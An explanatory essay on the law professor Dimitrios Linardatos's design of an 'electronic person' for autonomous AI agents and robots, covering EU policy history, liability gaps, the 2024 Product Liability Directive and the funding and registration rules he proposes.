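# Dimitrios Linardatos on the electronic person and legal status for AI agents

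## What is an electronic person, and where did the idea come from?

An electronic person, or ePerson, is a technical system, or an arrangement around such a system, to which lawmakers give its own legal capacity. It could hold rights, owe duties and pay damages out of its own funds. No EU statute provides for one. Lawyers discuss the idea because robots and software agents now make decisions that nobody explicitly programmed, and anyone who suffers a loss from such a decision needs a defendant. The usual defendants are the manufacturer, the owner and the user. An electronic person would be liable alongside them or ahead of them.

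Dimitrios Linardatos, a professor of private law at Saarland University, has designed an electronic person in detail. The design comes from his habilitation, the second thesis that qualifies German academics for a professorship, which he completed at the University of Mannheim in April 2021. He had previously worked for some years as a commercial lawyer and written a doctorate on liability in cashless payments. The book, *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht* (2021) ("Autonomous and Interconnected Agents in Civil Law"), runs to 652 pages and includes a draft statute. It won the 2021 research prize of the German Foundation for Law and Informatics, according to his list of publications, *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2025).

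### Legal capacity and the three risks

Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and owe duties. Every human being has it, and so does a company. A limited company that runs a delivery service owns its vans, owes its drivers their wages, and can sue and be sued. If one of its vans injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the company but generally cannot reach the shareholders' private savings. Lawyers call a non-human holder of rights and duties a juristic person. Its capacity is narrower than a human being's, since a company cannot marry or make a will.

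Lawmakers can narrow it much further by granting partial legal capacity, which covers only certain functions. For example, if the delivery company uses a program to order fuel and spare parts, the program might be able to conclude purchase contracts as the company's agent but have no other legal powers.

A company can act only through others, so private law also needs attribution, which means that a court treats an act or its consequences as a particular person's. When the purchasing manager signs a contract, for example, the company owes the price. This works smoothly as long as the process starts with somebody's decision. Linardatos calls the systems that make attribution harder "actants", a term the legal theorist Gunther Teubner also uses. He applies it to robots, software agents, bots and groups of agents that work together. He begins his chapter on legal problems, under a heading about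 gaps in responsibility, with three risks that German lawyers associate with actants.

Autonomy risk is the risk that a system will make a decision the people behind it could not have foreseen. For example, a delivery robot might learn over months of trips that a shortcut across a car park saves time, and then knock over a child there. If the manufacturer tested the robot properly and the operator maintained it, a claim that requires someone to have been careless will fail, even though the robot caused the injury.

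Association risk (*Verbundrisiko*) arises when human and machine contributions are too entangled to separate. For example, if an investment adviser and an advisory program work out a recommendation over several rounds, each revising the other's draft, and the client loses her savings, there may be no answer to whose mistake it was, because neither would have arrived at that recommendation alone.

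Network risk (*Vernetzungsrisiko*) is the risk that several connected systems cause harm that nobody can trace to one of them. For example, a driverless car brakes hard after combining a map update from a cloud service, a signal from a traffic light and a message from the car in front, and a motorcyclist runs into it. Each supplier can blame another's data. Each system may have worked as its maker intended, in which case more careful testing of the individual products would not have prevented the crash.

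A legislature could handle these cases without creating a new legal person by making the operator pay regardless of fault, which lawyers call strict liability. The risks may leave victims with no one to sue, but they don't determine who the defendant should be.

### Savigny, Gierke and the will of a machine

Linardatos starts with a more basic question, whether private law could recognize a machine as a person. His prologue reprints a 1908 parable in which five philosophers wake after a hundred years, see an electric tram and try to explain why it moves. Some of them attribute the movement to a horse that is imaginary, long dead or yet to come. A passing schoolboy tells them to look for the force instead of the horse.

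Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the nineteenth-century jurist whose account of Roman law shaped German private law, is the obvious authority against Linardatos, because he wrote that only the individual human being has legal capacity. Yet Savigny also accepted juristic persons, and Linardatos builds his case on how he did so. Linardatos reads him as accepting that associations and corporations exist and regarding only their standing as legal subjects as artificial. Savigny required the highest power in the state to approve that standing, and his famous "fiction" was, on this reading, simply the act of attributing it. Linardatos concludes that anyone who follows Savigny strictly today must reserve the personhood of machines to an act of the state, but need not rule it out. He concedes that sources nearly two centuries old contain nothing about machines.

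Linardatos also goes further than Savigny. He sides with the scholars, by his account now the majority, who hold that the legal order always attributes legal capacity, even to humans. Slaves in Roman law, for example, were human beings without legal capacity. The traditional view is that humans have legal capacity by nature and only companies receive it from the legal order.

Otto von Gierke, who championed the idea that associations are real and not fictitious, stood closer to Savigny on this point than the textbooks suggest. He left it to the law alone to decide whether a given thing is a legal subject, and could imagine a legal order that personified gods, animals, plots of land or documents. The two men differed over the form. Savigny wanted a grant by the state, whereas for Gierke an ordinary legal rule was enough, even a customary one. (Linardatos's own design combines a state permit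 with registration under statutory conditions.)

But Gierke also thought that ascribing personality to something that never had a will and never will have one was legal reasoning wholly detached from reality. Linardatos quotes this passage, which poses a problem for anyone who wants an electronic person, and makes it one of his guiding questions. He replies that he means a subject with a function in liability and company law, not a legal subject in the philosophical or moral sense. Its purpose is to channel responsibility and liability to one address, which he calls a "one-stop-shop approach", so it doesn't matter whether it has a will in the human sense. He also denies that the inherited meaning of "person" stands in the way, because he regards legal definitions as agreed abbreviations that have to be tested again whenever the world changes.

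This argument is convincing but limited. If legal capacity is something lawmakers attribute, no natural fact about machines stops them from attributing it to one. But they could also attribute it to a title deed, so the reasons to grant it have to come from contract and liability law. Linardatos himself acknowledges that the comparison with companies is imperfect, because an association arises when persons with legal capacity join together and an actant does not. In a footnote on terminology, he cites a dissenter, the American philosopher Morris Cohen. Cohen warned in 1919 that using old popular words in new senses always produces confusion, as seems to have happened in the political debate over the electronic person.

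### From the 2017 resolution to the present

The term became widely known through the European Parliament. Mady Delvaux, the rapporteur (the member in charge of the text), submitted the draft report *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* to the Legal Affairs Committee in May 2016. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), she wanted to open a discussion about liability for robots and did not claim that personhood was the best solution.

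The European Parliament's plenary adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February 2017. The text is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Members reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the less they can be considered simple tools, and that traditional rules might then fail to identify who must pay for damage. They nevertheless held that "at least at the present stage" a human must bear responsibility, not a robot. Paragraph 59 lists options for the Commission to examine when assessing the impact of future legislation. Most are conventional: compulsory insurance like that for cars, compensation funds, limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who pay into such a fund, and a public register number linking each robot to its fund.

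In the last point, (f), the Parliament asked the Commission to consider a specific legal status "in the long run", so that "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they cause. The Parliament added that this status might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal with third parties independently. It listed "at least a minor physical support" among the features of a smart robot, which would exclude pure software. The resolution was not binding, because the Parliament can ask the Commission to propose legislation but cannot propose it itself.

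Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018 protesting the paragraph, as a signatory recounts in the RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* that more than 150 experts backed the letter in April, and by 8 June it had 257 signatories. They called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and thought science fiction had distorted the Parliament's picture of robots.

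The signatories based their legal argument on the existing models of personhood. They argued that a status modelled on that of natural persons would give robots human rights, including rights to dignity, remuneration and citizenship, in the wording that Gizmodo quotes. This objection does not apply to a purely functional status. Companies own property and sign contracts without being citizens, and point (f) contains no rights for robots, only a duty to pay. The signatories' objection to the company model is better. They argued that a juristic person implies natural persons behind it who represent and direct it, as UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reports. Linardatos notes the same gap in his own comparison.

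A more technical rejection followed in November 2019 from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group of lawyers that the Commission had set up. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the group did not object to the concept itself. It accepted that legal personality comes in many forms and could in theory consist of obligations alone, but saw no need for it at the time. Lawyers can generally trace the harm caused by even fully autonomous technology to risks for which existing persons are answerable. Where they can't, the group preferred new rules aimed at those persons.

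The experts mainly argued that an electronic person without assets would be useless as a defendant. Each one would therefore need a fund, and a fund of fixed size would cap liability. Their example was a driverless car that is itself liable for accidents. Somebody has to pay its insurance premiums or provide it with assets. If the money falls short, victims will seek compensation from whoever benefits from the car. If the money matches what victims would receive under existing rules, personhood is "a mere formality".

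This dilemma is hard to escape when the question is how much a victim gets. It has less force when the question is how long and at what expense the victim must search for the right defendant, which is the problem that association and network risk create. The group proposed another remedy for that problem. If several firms jointly supply a commercial and technological unit, and the victim can prove that some element of it caused the harm in a way that triggers liability but cannot prove which element, all the firms should be jointly and severally liable. Each would owe the victim the whole loss and could recover shares from the others. A section of Linardatos's book compares the ePerson with this alternative. The experts limited their verdict to liability and took no position on company law, such as whether an AI system might sit on a board.

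Parliament then changed course. On 20 October 2020 it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In paragraph 7, Parliament stated that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It conceded in the same paragraph that it may be very difficult or even impossible to trace a harmful action back to a specific human input or design decision, which is most of the factual premise behind the electronic person. To get around this problem, it proposed holding liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. It asked for strict liability for high-risk autonomous systems, and for joint and several liability where a system has more than one operator. A resolution on intellectual property of the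 same day also rejected legal personality for AI, as noted in Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework*.

Linardatos finished his manuscript in March 2021, five months after that vote, and cites both the expert group and the Parliament's draft rules. His project is separate from paragraph 59(f) and differs from it in substance. The Parliament was considering robots with a physical body, starting with the most sophisticated. Linardatos includes pure software and even organisations that run on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and he asks what a new legal subject would do for the people around the machine. Point (f) is a single sentence without conditions, whereas he drafts rules on registration, organisation and funding. The fund and the register number, which the Parliament had listed as separate options, become parts of the electronic person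 in his book. He works mainly within German private law. According to RENFORCE Blog, the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries questioned at a 2018 seminar in Utrecht whether the Union has the power to confer legal personality on robots.

Paragraph 7 of the 2020 resolution is still the plainest guide to the EU institutions' position in 2025 and 2026, and later measures are consistent with it. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product for which the manufacturer is liable. In 2025 the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims. Many members of the Parliament criticised the decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*. That dispute was about how to hold existing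 persons liable. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, recommended strict liability for high-risk systems with a single responsible operator. The aim is close to Linardatos's, since both want a single party to be liable for every claim, but in Bertolini's proposal that party is an operator rather than the machine.

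## When does Linardatos think private law needs an electronic person?

Linardatos turns to the electronic person for systems to which many parties contribute, and only after he has tried to solve each problem with rules about existing persons. He concedes in his introduction that legal practice currently seems to manage with the traditional concepts of attribution, and he justifies the project by pointing to a future he can see only in outline. His chapter on legal problems covers contracts, contractual liability, manufacturers and users, and in each area he looks for a human being or a company that can answer for the machine.

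### When a machine makes the contract

In German law a contract needs two matching declarations of intent. If a delivery company's purchasing program chooses a supplier overnight, negotiates a price and orders 10,000 litres of diesel, nobody at the company has formed an intention to buy that diesel. Lawyers have several ways to bind the company anyway. Some treat the program as a messenger delivering the company's decision, even though nobody there made that decision. Others hold the company to the order because it switched the program on, or compare it to someone who signs a blank form and lets someone else fill it in. Linardatos groups these explanations under the heading "unbalanced" and proposes attribution by risk instead. Under this approach, a business that uses an autonomous program for its own dealings generally also bears the risk of declarations it did not foresee.

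Linardatos takes the law of agency as his model. A human purchasing agent also decides what to order, and the order binds the company if it is within the agent's authority. He thinks agency law is easier to apply coherently than the main rival theory, which treats the program's output as the company's own declaration in an objective sense. Agency law also makes it clearer whom the declaration binds, and it has rules on whose knowledge counts.

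Linardatos discusses three weak points in the comparison between a program and an agent. First, an agent makes its own declaration, which seems to require a will. Second, section 165 of the German Civil Code allows people with limited capacity, such as minors, to act as agents, but it is still written for human beings. Third, section 179 makes an agent who acts without authority personally liable to the other side, and a program has no money. He nevertheless keeps the model, in which the program works much like an agent but has no rights or duties of its own.

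Linardatos sees possible room for an artificial person in contract law in two situations. The first is when association and network risks are strong. For example, the purchasing programs of fifty companies might pool their orders and bargain as a group, so that nobody can say afterwards which program acted for whom. The second is when lawmakers decide they want such a person for economic or political reasons. He does not claim that contract law would fail without one in either situation.

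### Helpers, manufacturers and users

If a removal company's worker drops a customer's piano, the customer can claim from the company, because section 278 of the Civil Code makes a debtor liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform a contract. If a robot drops the piano, section 278 does not apply as written, because a robot is not a person and cannot be at fault. A company that chose and maintained its robot carefully might then owe nothing. To close this gap, Linardatos applies section 278 to "helper machines" by analogy. One of his reasons is equal treatment, since a company should not be able to avoid liability by replacing workers with machines. Another is that the analogy limits the manufacturer's liability. The company knows where and how it uses the robot, so it should bear some of the risk.

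He thinks courts should take the standard from the contract rather than look for a machine equivalent of fault. The court would ask whether the piano arrived undamaged, not what a careful robot would have done. He also limits the analogy by distinguishing machines that are capable of autonomy from those acting autonomously at the time, looking at each machine's purpose and surroundings case by case. He separates machines that perform a contract from those that are only part of a production process.

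A pedestrian whom the robot hits has no contract with anyone, so section 278 does not help her. She can turn to the manufacturer, whom EU law has made liable for defective products without proof of fault since 1985. Linardatos accepts the manufacturer as a defendant but found five gaps in the law as it stood in 2021:

- Manufacturers did not have to pay for defects that nobody could have discovered when they put the product on the market.
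- If a customer bought hardware and software separately, it was hard to say who had made the finished product.
- Data services, such as a live map, generally fell outside the rules, a blanket exclusion that he criticised.
- Victims had to prove the defect, which is especially difficult in connected systems.
- Manufacturers had no duty, independent of fault, to monitor products after the sale and retrofit them.

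Holding users liable is harder to justify. German scholars have compared the user of an autonomous system to an employer, a parent, an animal keeper, a building owner and a car keeper. Linardatos criticises the method behind these analogies. He also rejects several popular justifications for making users pay, including that the danger is new and that users profit from the machine. He keeps the justification based on activity level, meaning how often someone engages in a risky activity rather than how carefully. Suppose that a robot trip earns its operator €1 and causes €2 of harm on average, even with perfect care. An operator that is liable only for carelessness will run as many trips as possible, because it doesn't pay for the harm. Under strict liability, it would lose €1 per trip and stop.

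He therefore proposes strict liability for users as a catch-all rule that would not displace special statutes, such as the one that makes car keepers liable. The rule would cover only certain risks. His criteria include how widely and severely a system can cause harm, whether other people can avoid it, and who created and controls the source of danger. His argument for a new legal subject starts from another criterion, whether the user is a suitable person to hold liable.

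### The economic case for a new legal subject

If one company owns a delivery robot, a second rents it out, a third runs the software remotely and a shop uses it for an afternoon, it is not obvious who "the user" is. Linardatos discusses such sharing arrangements immediately before he gives his reasons for an artificial legal subject, which are mainly economic.

Linardatos begins with how a fund spreads losses. If everyone who contributes to a system also pays into its fund, no single firm has to absorb a large claim. He then addresses the usual objection, moral hazard, which is the tendency of insured people to take less care.

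Linardatos takes his central argument from Ronald Coase, the economist who explained in 1937 why firms exist. People could in principle buy every task on the market, but finding partners, negotiating and enforcing contracts all cost money. A firm avoids some of these transaction costs by putting one organisation in the middle. Linardatos sees the electronic person as such a hub for the parties around a machine. Four firms that deal with each other directly have six relationships to manage, and ten firms have 45, whereas with a hub they need only four and ten. The argument recurs throughout the book, and every page the index lists for the ePerson is also listed under the reduction of transaction costs.

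Another reason is easier proof, since a victim who claims from the electronic person does not have to find out which firm's component failed. Linardatos also proposes to set each firm's contribution to the fund automatically, and connects this with data recorders and with liability in proportion to each party's share. Firms whose components cause more harm could then pay more. This would restore firms' incentive to take care, which a common fund tends to weaken. He adds that the electronic person must not be used to shield individual firms from liability.

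The obvious alternative, the expert group's joint and several liability, also gives the victim a single defendant. The two approaches differ in what happens between the firms afterwards. A calculation with invented figures, not Linardatos's, shows how large that difference could be.

Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian and causes a loss of €100,000. The manufacturer, the navigation software supplier, the map service and the fleet operator are all responsible. The pedestrian claims the full amount from the manufacturer, which then has to recover the other three firms' shares from them. If each of these three disputes costs €10,000 in legal and expert fees, the firms spend €30,000 on deciding who pays. With one such accident a year for every 100 robots, that comes to €300 per robot per year. An electronic person whose fund pays the pedestrian and makes the disputes unnecessary would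 save this amount, so it is worth having only if it costs less than €300 per robot per year to run. The €100,000 doesn't affect the comparison, because the firms bear it either way.

If the robots become ten times safer, this saving falls to €30, while registration and administration probably cost about the same as before. The technology behind the automatic contributions also reduces the saving. If a data recorder can reliably show how much each firm contributed to an accident, the three disputes will cost far less than €10,000 each even without an electronic person.

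The firms could also agree on fixed shares in advance. Insurers have long made such agreements with each other, and Linardatos repeatedly refers to them in his economic argument. Four firms that run a fleet together for years could easily sign one. This is much harder for the suppliers of a driverless car that reacts to signals from vehicles and traffic lights it hasn't encountered before, because they don't know in advance which other firms will be involved in an accident. The economic case for an electronic person is therefore strongest where the contributors are numerous, change constantly and have no contracts with each other, but those firms are also the hardest to bring into a common fund.

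### His work before and after the book

Linardatos seems to have come to the subject through liability. In October 2018 he gave a talk to insurance lawyers in Düsseldorf called "Künstliche Intelligenz und Verantwortung" ("Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility"), according to *Vorträge* (2025), his list of selected talks. He published an article with the same title in 2019, and in April that year he used the title again for a talk in Bremen, with a subtitle that mentioned company management, dilemma situations and data law. None of this shows that he already favoured an electronic person. In January 2021, shortly before he finished the book, he also responded to the Commission's consultation on liability rules for AI.

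Linardatos lists no later title on the electronic person among his publications up to January 2025 or his talks up to May 2025. He has written and lectured mostly on rules that bind existing firms, for example in a 2024 article on high-risk AI systems and how responsibility shifts along the value chain. This doesn't prove that he changed his mind, because he had just finished a long book on the subject and the EU was producing a great deal of legislation for a professor of digital law to explain.

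### What the new product liability law changes

One of those laws, the new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), closes much of the gap that Linardatos described in 2021. It applies to products that manufacturers put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, so older robots stay under the old law. He examined the Directive in a Salzburg lecture on 9 December 2025, *Digitale Dienste analog gedacht?* (2025) ("Digital services in analogue terms?"). He noted that its predecessor had mattered little in practice, with only 547 product liability lawsuits in the whole EU between 2000 and 2016.

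The Directive treats even software that runs on the manufacturer's server as a product. A connected service, such as traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component if the product needs it to work or to be safe. The manufacturer of the finished product is also liable for defective components, including services that it did not develop but deliberately made accessible through its product. Linardatos concludes that the new law channels liability to this end manufacturer. It is enough that the manufacturer chose to let the service affect the physical world, even if the manufacturer cannot alter the service. Typically, only the manufacturer has an overview of the whole product.

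This is close to an idea Linardatos had considered himself. The index of his book gives the same page for a fictitious end manufacturer, the channelling of liability and the link between control and liability. EU lawmakers have thus built a version of his one-stop shop in which claimants go to an existing company.

The Directive also changes the point in time at which courts assess a product's safety. Under the old law, they assessed the product as it was when it left the factory, which made little sense for software that learns and receives updates. Manufacturers now remain responsible for as long as they control the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A manufacturer that fails to provide a necessary safety update cannot defend itself by arguing that the product was safe when sold. Linardatos describes updating as an *Obliegenheit*, a burden that nobody can enforce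 in court, though a manufacturer that neglects it weakens its own legal position. In 2021 he had noted the absence of a retrofitting duty, and this burden falls somewhat short of one.

The biggest change for victims is in the rules of evidence. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product breaches safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctions. If the technology is so complex that she still cannot prove her case after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. Linardatos reads "likely" as requiring less than a preponderance of probability. He regards this as a considerable departure from the principle that claimants prove their own case, and wonders whether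 it goes too far. He adds that service providers now carry a heavy procedural burden even though they may know no more about the product than the victim does.

Germany has followed the Directive with a new Product Liability Act. The government sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), to the Bundesrat in December 2025. In March 2026 the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce objected to the disclosure rules on grounds of procedural fairness, in a submission reprinted by the Bundestag's legal committee in *Anlagenkonvolut* (2026). The Bundestag passed the act in early October 2026, according to the coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules apply from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). The reform also abolishes liability caps, as the medical technology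 association BVMed notes in *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), so a victim who can claim against a solvent manufacturer has little to gain from an electronic person with a fund of fixed size.

The Directive leaves gaps because it still requires a defect. Courts can consider how a product learns and how it foreseeably interacts with other products, which reduces network risk, but some accidents will happen even though every system was reasonably safe. Article 11 also still lets manufacturers avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered, which are the clearest case of autonomy risk, although the test now covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product.

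The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not damage to property that the victim uses exclusively for work. It also does not cover purely financial loss, so an investor who loses her savings after a program's bad advice cannot rely on it. Nor does it determine whether a purchasing program's order binds the company.

The operators of AI systems are the largest omission. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have given people suing operators for negligence access to evidence about high-risk systems, and allowed courts to presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Without it, a German claimant suing a fleet operator for negligence has to rely on the ordinary rules of proof. German lawmakers could still introduce Linardatos's strict liability for users, because the Product Liability Directive does not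 affect claims based on something other than a defect.

The disputes between the firms also remain. In the robot example, the pedestrian can usually claim the full €100,000 from the manufacturer if the map service's data made the robot unsafe. But the manufacturer still has to recover shares from the other firms, and the €30,000 remains. The argument from transaction costs is therefore the least weakened of Linardatos's reasons for an electronic person. The savings would go mainly to the firms.

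## How would Linardatos's electronic person be set up and run?

Linardatos's electronic person needs a permit, a register entry, a published purpose, someone to look after it and money to pay damages. Suppose the four firms from the delivery robot example want an electronic person for a fleet of 100 robots. The fleet and all the figures are illustrations and do not come from Linardatos. The table of contents and subject index of his book show which conditions the firms would have to meet and in what order, but not the wording of each rule.

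### A permit and a register entry

Lawmakers can create juristic persons in two ways. In a concession system, a juristic person needs a state permit to come into existence. German stock corporations needed one until 1870. In a normative system, a statute sets the conditions, and anyone who meets them can demand registration. German private limited companies (GmbHs) are formed this way today. The registry court cannot refuse to register a GmbH just because it dislikes the founders' business.

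Linardatos combines permits with statutory conditions. A permit requirement lets an authority examine a system before it gains legal capacity, which is useful while nobody has experience with electronic persons. But permits are slow, and applicants can't easily predict the outcome. Statutory conditions make the outcome more predictable, and outsiders can use a register to see who they are dealing with. German foundations already work in a similar way. A state authority has to recognise each one, but the founder has a right to recognition if the statutory conditions are met.

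The index places the reduction of transaction costs in the pages on permits and registration, so Linardatos may want the authority to ask whether a new legal person would make dealings between the firms cheaper. It could do so for the robot fleet, but it would not for a robot vacuum cleaner with one manufacturer and one owner.

Linardatos begins his proposal with four building blocks: an identity, a purpose, an organisation that can act, and assets from which its debts can be paid. A later doctoral thesis from Tübingen, Hawighorst's *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Legal Subjectivity for Artificial Intelligence", 2026), has much the same list. It covers when legal capacity begins and ends, the name, a duty to register, representation and liability assets.

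### Identity and purpose

The first material condition is that outsiders can identify the electronic person. Linardatos discusses a labelling duty, a register number, a signature and a seat. If a robot injured a pedestrian, she would learn from the label that an electronic person was involved, and she could use the number to find its register entry. The seat, if it works as a company's does, would determine which court hears her claim. The signature matters more for contracts, because an electronic signature lets a supplier check that an order came from the holder of a particular key.

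One of his opponents, the law professor Thomas Riehm, considers this condition a reason to reject the whole idea. Müller (2023), in *Der Einsatz Digitaler Agenten im Rechtsverkehr* ("The Use of Digital Agents in Legal Transactions"), divides Riehm's objection into two parts. The first is that software agents are often hard to tell apart, especially when several work together, although robots with a body are easier to distinguish. The second is that it is unclear when a program has enough autonomy to count as an agent at all. A register number helps only with the first problem, and only if someone has already decided what the number belongs to.

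The firms must also give the electronic person a purpose and publish it. Linardatos examines what a stated purpose does for an association and whether it can do the same for an artificial person. A company's stated purpose limits what managers may use the assets for and lets outsiders know what to expect. The fleet's purpose might be to deliver parcels within a city. If the robots later started patrolling car parks at night, the risks would be different, and the fund might be too small.

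The index lists the abbreviation "RmbH", apparently a robot version of GmbH, in the section on publicity. German companies must include "GmbH" or a similar addition in their name to warn trading partners that liability is limited. A similar suffix would make sense for an electronic person that pays only from its own fund.

### Does it need human members or managers?

Linardatos's electronic person appears to have no members comparable to a company's shareholders. His introduction describes his subject as "personenfrei", free of persons. He also notes a difference between the two classical theories that helps his case. Under Savigny's, a juristic person is said to survive the loss of all its members, while under Gierke's it cannot. German law already allows a juristic person without members in the foundation, which consists of assets dedicated to a purpose.

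Doing without human managers is harder. A foundation needs a board, and the managing director of a GmbH must be a human being. Linardatos examines both foundation law and company law, and in company law he concentrates on the managers' liability. Managers who breach their duties have to compensate the company with their own money, which gives them a reason to look after other people's. This threat has no effect on a program because it has no money of its own to lose.

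His design therefore includes representatives and administrators. The titles suggest that a representative acts for the electronic person in dealings with others and an administrator looks after the system and its affairs. The index first lists both roles in his survey of foreign law. That survey also covers the "technology arrangement", a term from a Maltese statute, so he may have found a model there. The index lists the roles again in his discussion of human members, alongside the duty to file for insolvency. German managers normally have three weeks to file once their company can no longer pay its debts. Somebody would have to file for the robot fleet, and a court must be able to hold that person responsible for filing late.

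These roles partly address the complaint that an electronic person has no human beings behind it, but they also cost money. If an administrator for the fleet of 100 robots works one day a week and charges €20,000 a year, that alone adds €200 per robot, two thirds of the €300 that the firms would save on disputes in the earlier example. An administrator who looks after several fleets would cost less per robot.

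### Equity or insurance

Linardatos discusses the fund at greater length than any other condition and compares two ways of providing it. Under the equity solution, the contributors pay money into the electronic person, which compensates victims from its own assets. Under the insurance solution, an insurer pays. He treats the choice as one of legal policy and also considers combining the two. According to Müller, the law professor Gerhard Wagner likewise accepts either minimum assets or compulsory insurance, because users could otherwise shift the risks of their machines onto victims.

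The cost comparison below uses the earlier figures of one accident a year on average and a €100,000 loss per accident, and assumes that accidents happen independently. As before, it counts only costs beyond the losses themselves. Some years will have no accidents and others three or four. A fund of €400,000 would cover the losses in all but about one year in 270. If the firms could earn five percentage points more by investing that money in their own businesses, the fund would cost them €20,000 a year, or €200 per robot. Insurance would cost the same if the insurer added 20 percent to the expected claims for its expenses and profit.

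Combining the fund with insurance is cheaper. If the fund pays for the first accident each year and the insurer for any others, the firms need only €100,000 of equity, and the insurer's expected claims fall to about €37,000.

| Arrangement | Money in the fund | Additional cost per robot and year | When cover ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity only | €400,000 | €200 | With the fifth accident in a year |
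| Insurance only | None | €200 | At the limit of the policy |
| Equity for the first accident, insurance for the rest | €100,000 | €124 | At the limit of the policy |

This is because the last €100,000 of a pure equity fund goes unused in 98 years out of 100. In practice insurers charge a higher margin for rare, large losses, which would reduce the advantage. The combination also gives the firms a reason to prevent accidents, because they lose their own money first.

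A larger fund also needs less money per robot, because good and bad luck even out. A fund for 10,000 robots would need about €13 million to be equally safe, or €1,300 per robot instead of €4,000. Insurers pool risks across many customers in the same way. But pooling fails when the accidents have a common cause. If a faulty software update makes all 100 robots misjudge kerbs on the same morning, the damage could be €10 million, and the €400,000 fund would cover 4 percent of it. Linardatos includes such accumulation risks in his comparison of the two solutions. They are a serious problem for connected systems, and an insurer would probably cap its cover because of them.

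Insurance is also hard to price for new technology, because insurers need past claims to calculate a premium and a system that has just come onto the market has none. Equity avoids this problem, but the authority would then have to guess how large the fund should be.

Linardatos regards an entry cost as indispensable, whichever solution lawmakers choose. He links it to a "Seriositätsschwelle", or seriousness threshold, a term that German lawyers also use for the minimum capital of a GmbH, currently €25,000. Founders who put their own money at risk are more likely to have a genuine business. An entry cost matters even more for software than for companies, because a program could fill in a thousand applications in an afternoon, which at €500 each would cost half a million euros.

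The equity solution also needs rules on how contributors pay into the fund and how the money stays there. Without an asset lock, the four firms could take out the €400,000 the day before a court awards it to the pedestrian. Company law similarly bars a GmbH from paying its shareholders out of the assets it needs to cover its share capital. The lock also limits how far the firms can use an electronic person to shield themselves.

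### Technical conditions, changes and dissolution

An electronic person must also meet technical conditions. Linardatos lists robustness, resilience and "updateability". A robust delivery robot copes with snow on its camera, and a resilient one can recover after a failure or an attack. Updateability means that someone can correct the software once the robot is in service.

He also returns here to the "will to survive", another of Riehm's objections. In Müller's account, Riehm argues that only a subject that cares about financial or existential losses will respond to legal incentives, and that a subject without this will is a danger to everyone else in the market. The index lists the will to survive on the same page as robustness, resilience and updateability, which suggests that Linardatos replaces it at least partly with technical properties. This does not fully answer the objection, because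 software can recover quickly from a crash without caring about financial losses. The contributors do care about them, however, if they lose their equity when the fund pays. Under a pure insurance solution, this incentive depends on whether the insurer raises premiums after an accident.

Once the firms have met all the material conditions, they complete the formal step of registration. A separate procedure applies if a material element changes later. It would cover a new purpose, such as the night patrols, but updates are harder. A supplier may update a robot's software every month. If each update required a new examination, the electronic person would discourage updates that the law requires. If no update did, the robots might be running a completely different system after two years from the one the authority approved. Lawmakers would need a threshold, for example that an update requires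 a new examination only if it extends what the robots can do or where they can go.

Linardatos also sets rules for how an electronic person ends. He sets conditions for an existence without a time limit, and the index links dissolution to the duty to file for insolvency. The main practical difficulty is that victims may sue late. If the firms scrap the fleet in June and share out the fund in July, a pedestrian who discovers a spinal injury in September can claim only from the firms. Shareholders of a GmbH in liquidation have to wait a year after the public call to creditors before dividing what remains, and an electronic person would need at least a similar delay.

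### The draft statute

Linardatos turns the design into a draft statute at the end of the book, after discussing where it belongs in the legal order. The common rules for all artificial legal subjects take up about six pages, followed by two pages on "synthetic organisations" and then the rules on the fund. These include separate proposals for insurance and for equity, and Linardatos leaves the choice between them to lawmakers.

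An electronic person needs rules on court procedure because its liability is of little use to a victim who can't sue it. It needs the capacity to be a party to a lawsuit, and someone has to receive the claim and appear in court on its behalf.

Linardatos keeps the last part of the draft, on attributing the behaviour of autonomous and connected systems, separate from the rules on artificial persons. According to the index, this part deals with force majeure, a traditional defence to strict liability that covers events such as earthquakes. A German legislature that rejects the electronic person could still adopt this part alone, including his solutions for contracts, helper machines and users.

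He also proposes that the structural features vary from case to case. A program that orders up to €5,000 of diesel a month doesn't need the same fund as a fleet of robots on public pavements, and may not need the same number of people to supervise it.

### Organisations that run on a blockchain

The draft covers synthetic organisations because some actants are built around a program on a blockchain rather than a machine. The best-known type is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Mäsch, in *Das auf eine Dechentralised Autonomous Organisation (DAO) anwendbare Recht* ("The Law Applicable to a DAO"), describes it roughly as several people pursuing a common purpose through program code. Members join, contribute and decide over the internet, and the code carries out their decisions automatically. Linardatos also considers software organisations that have no members at all.

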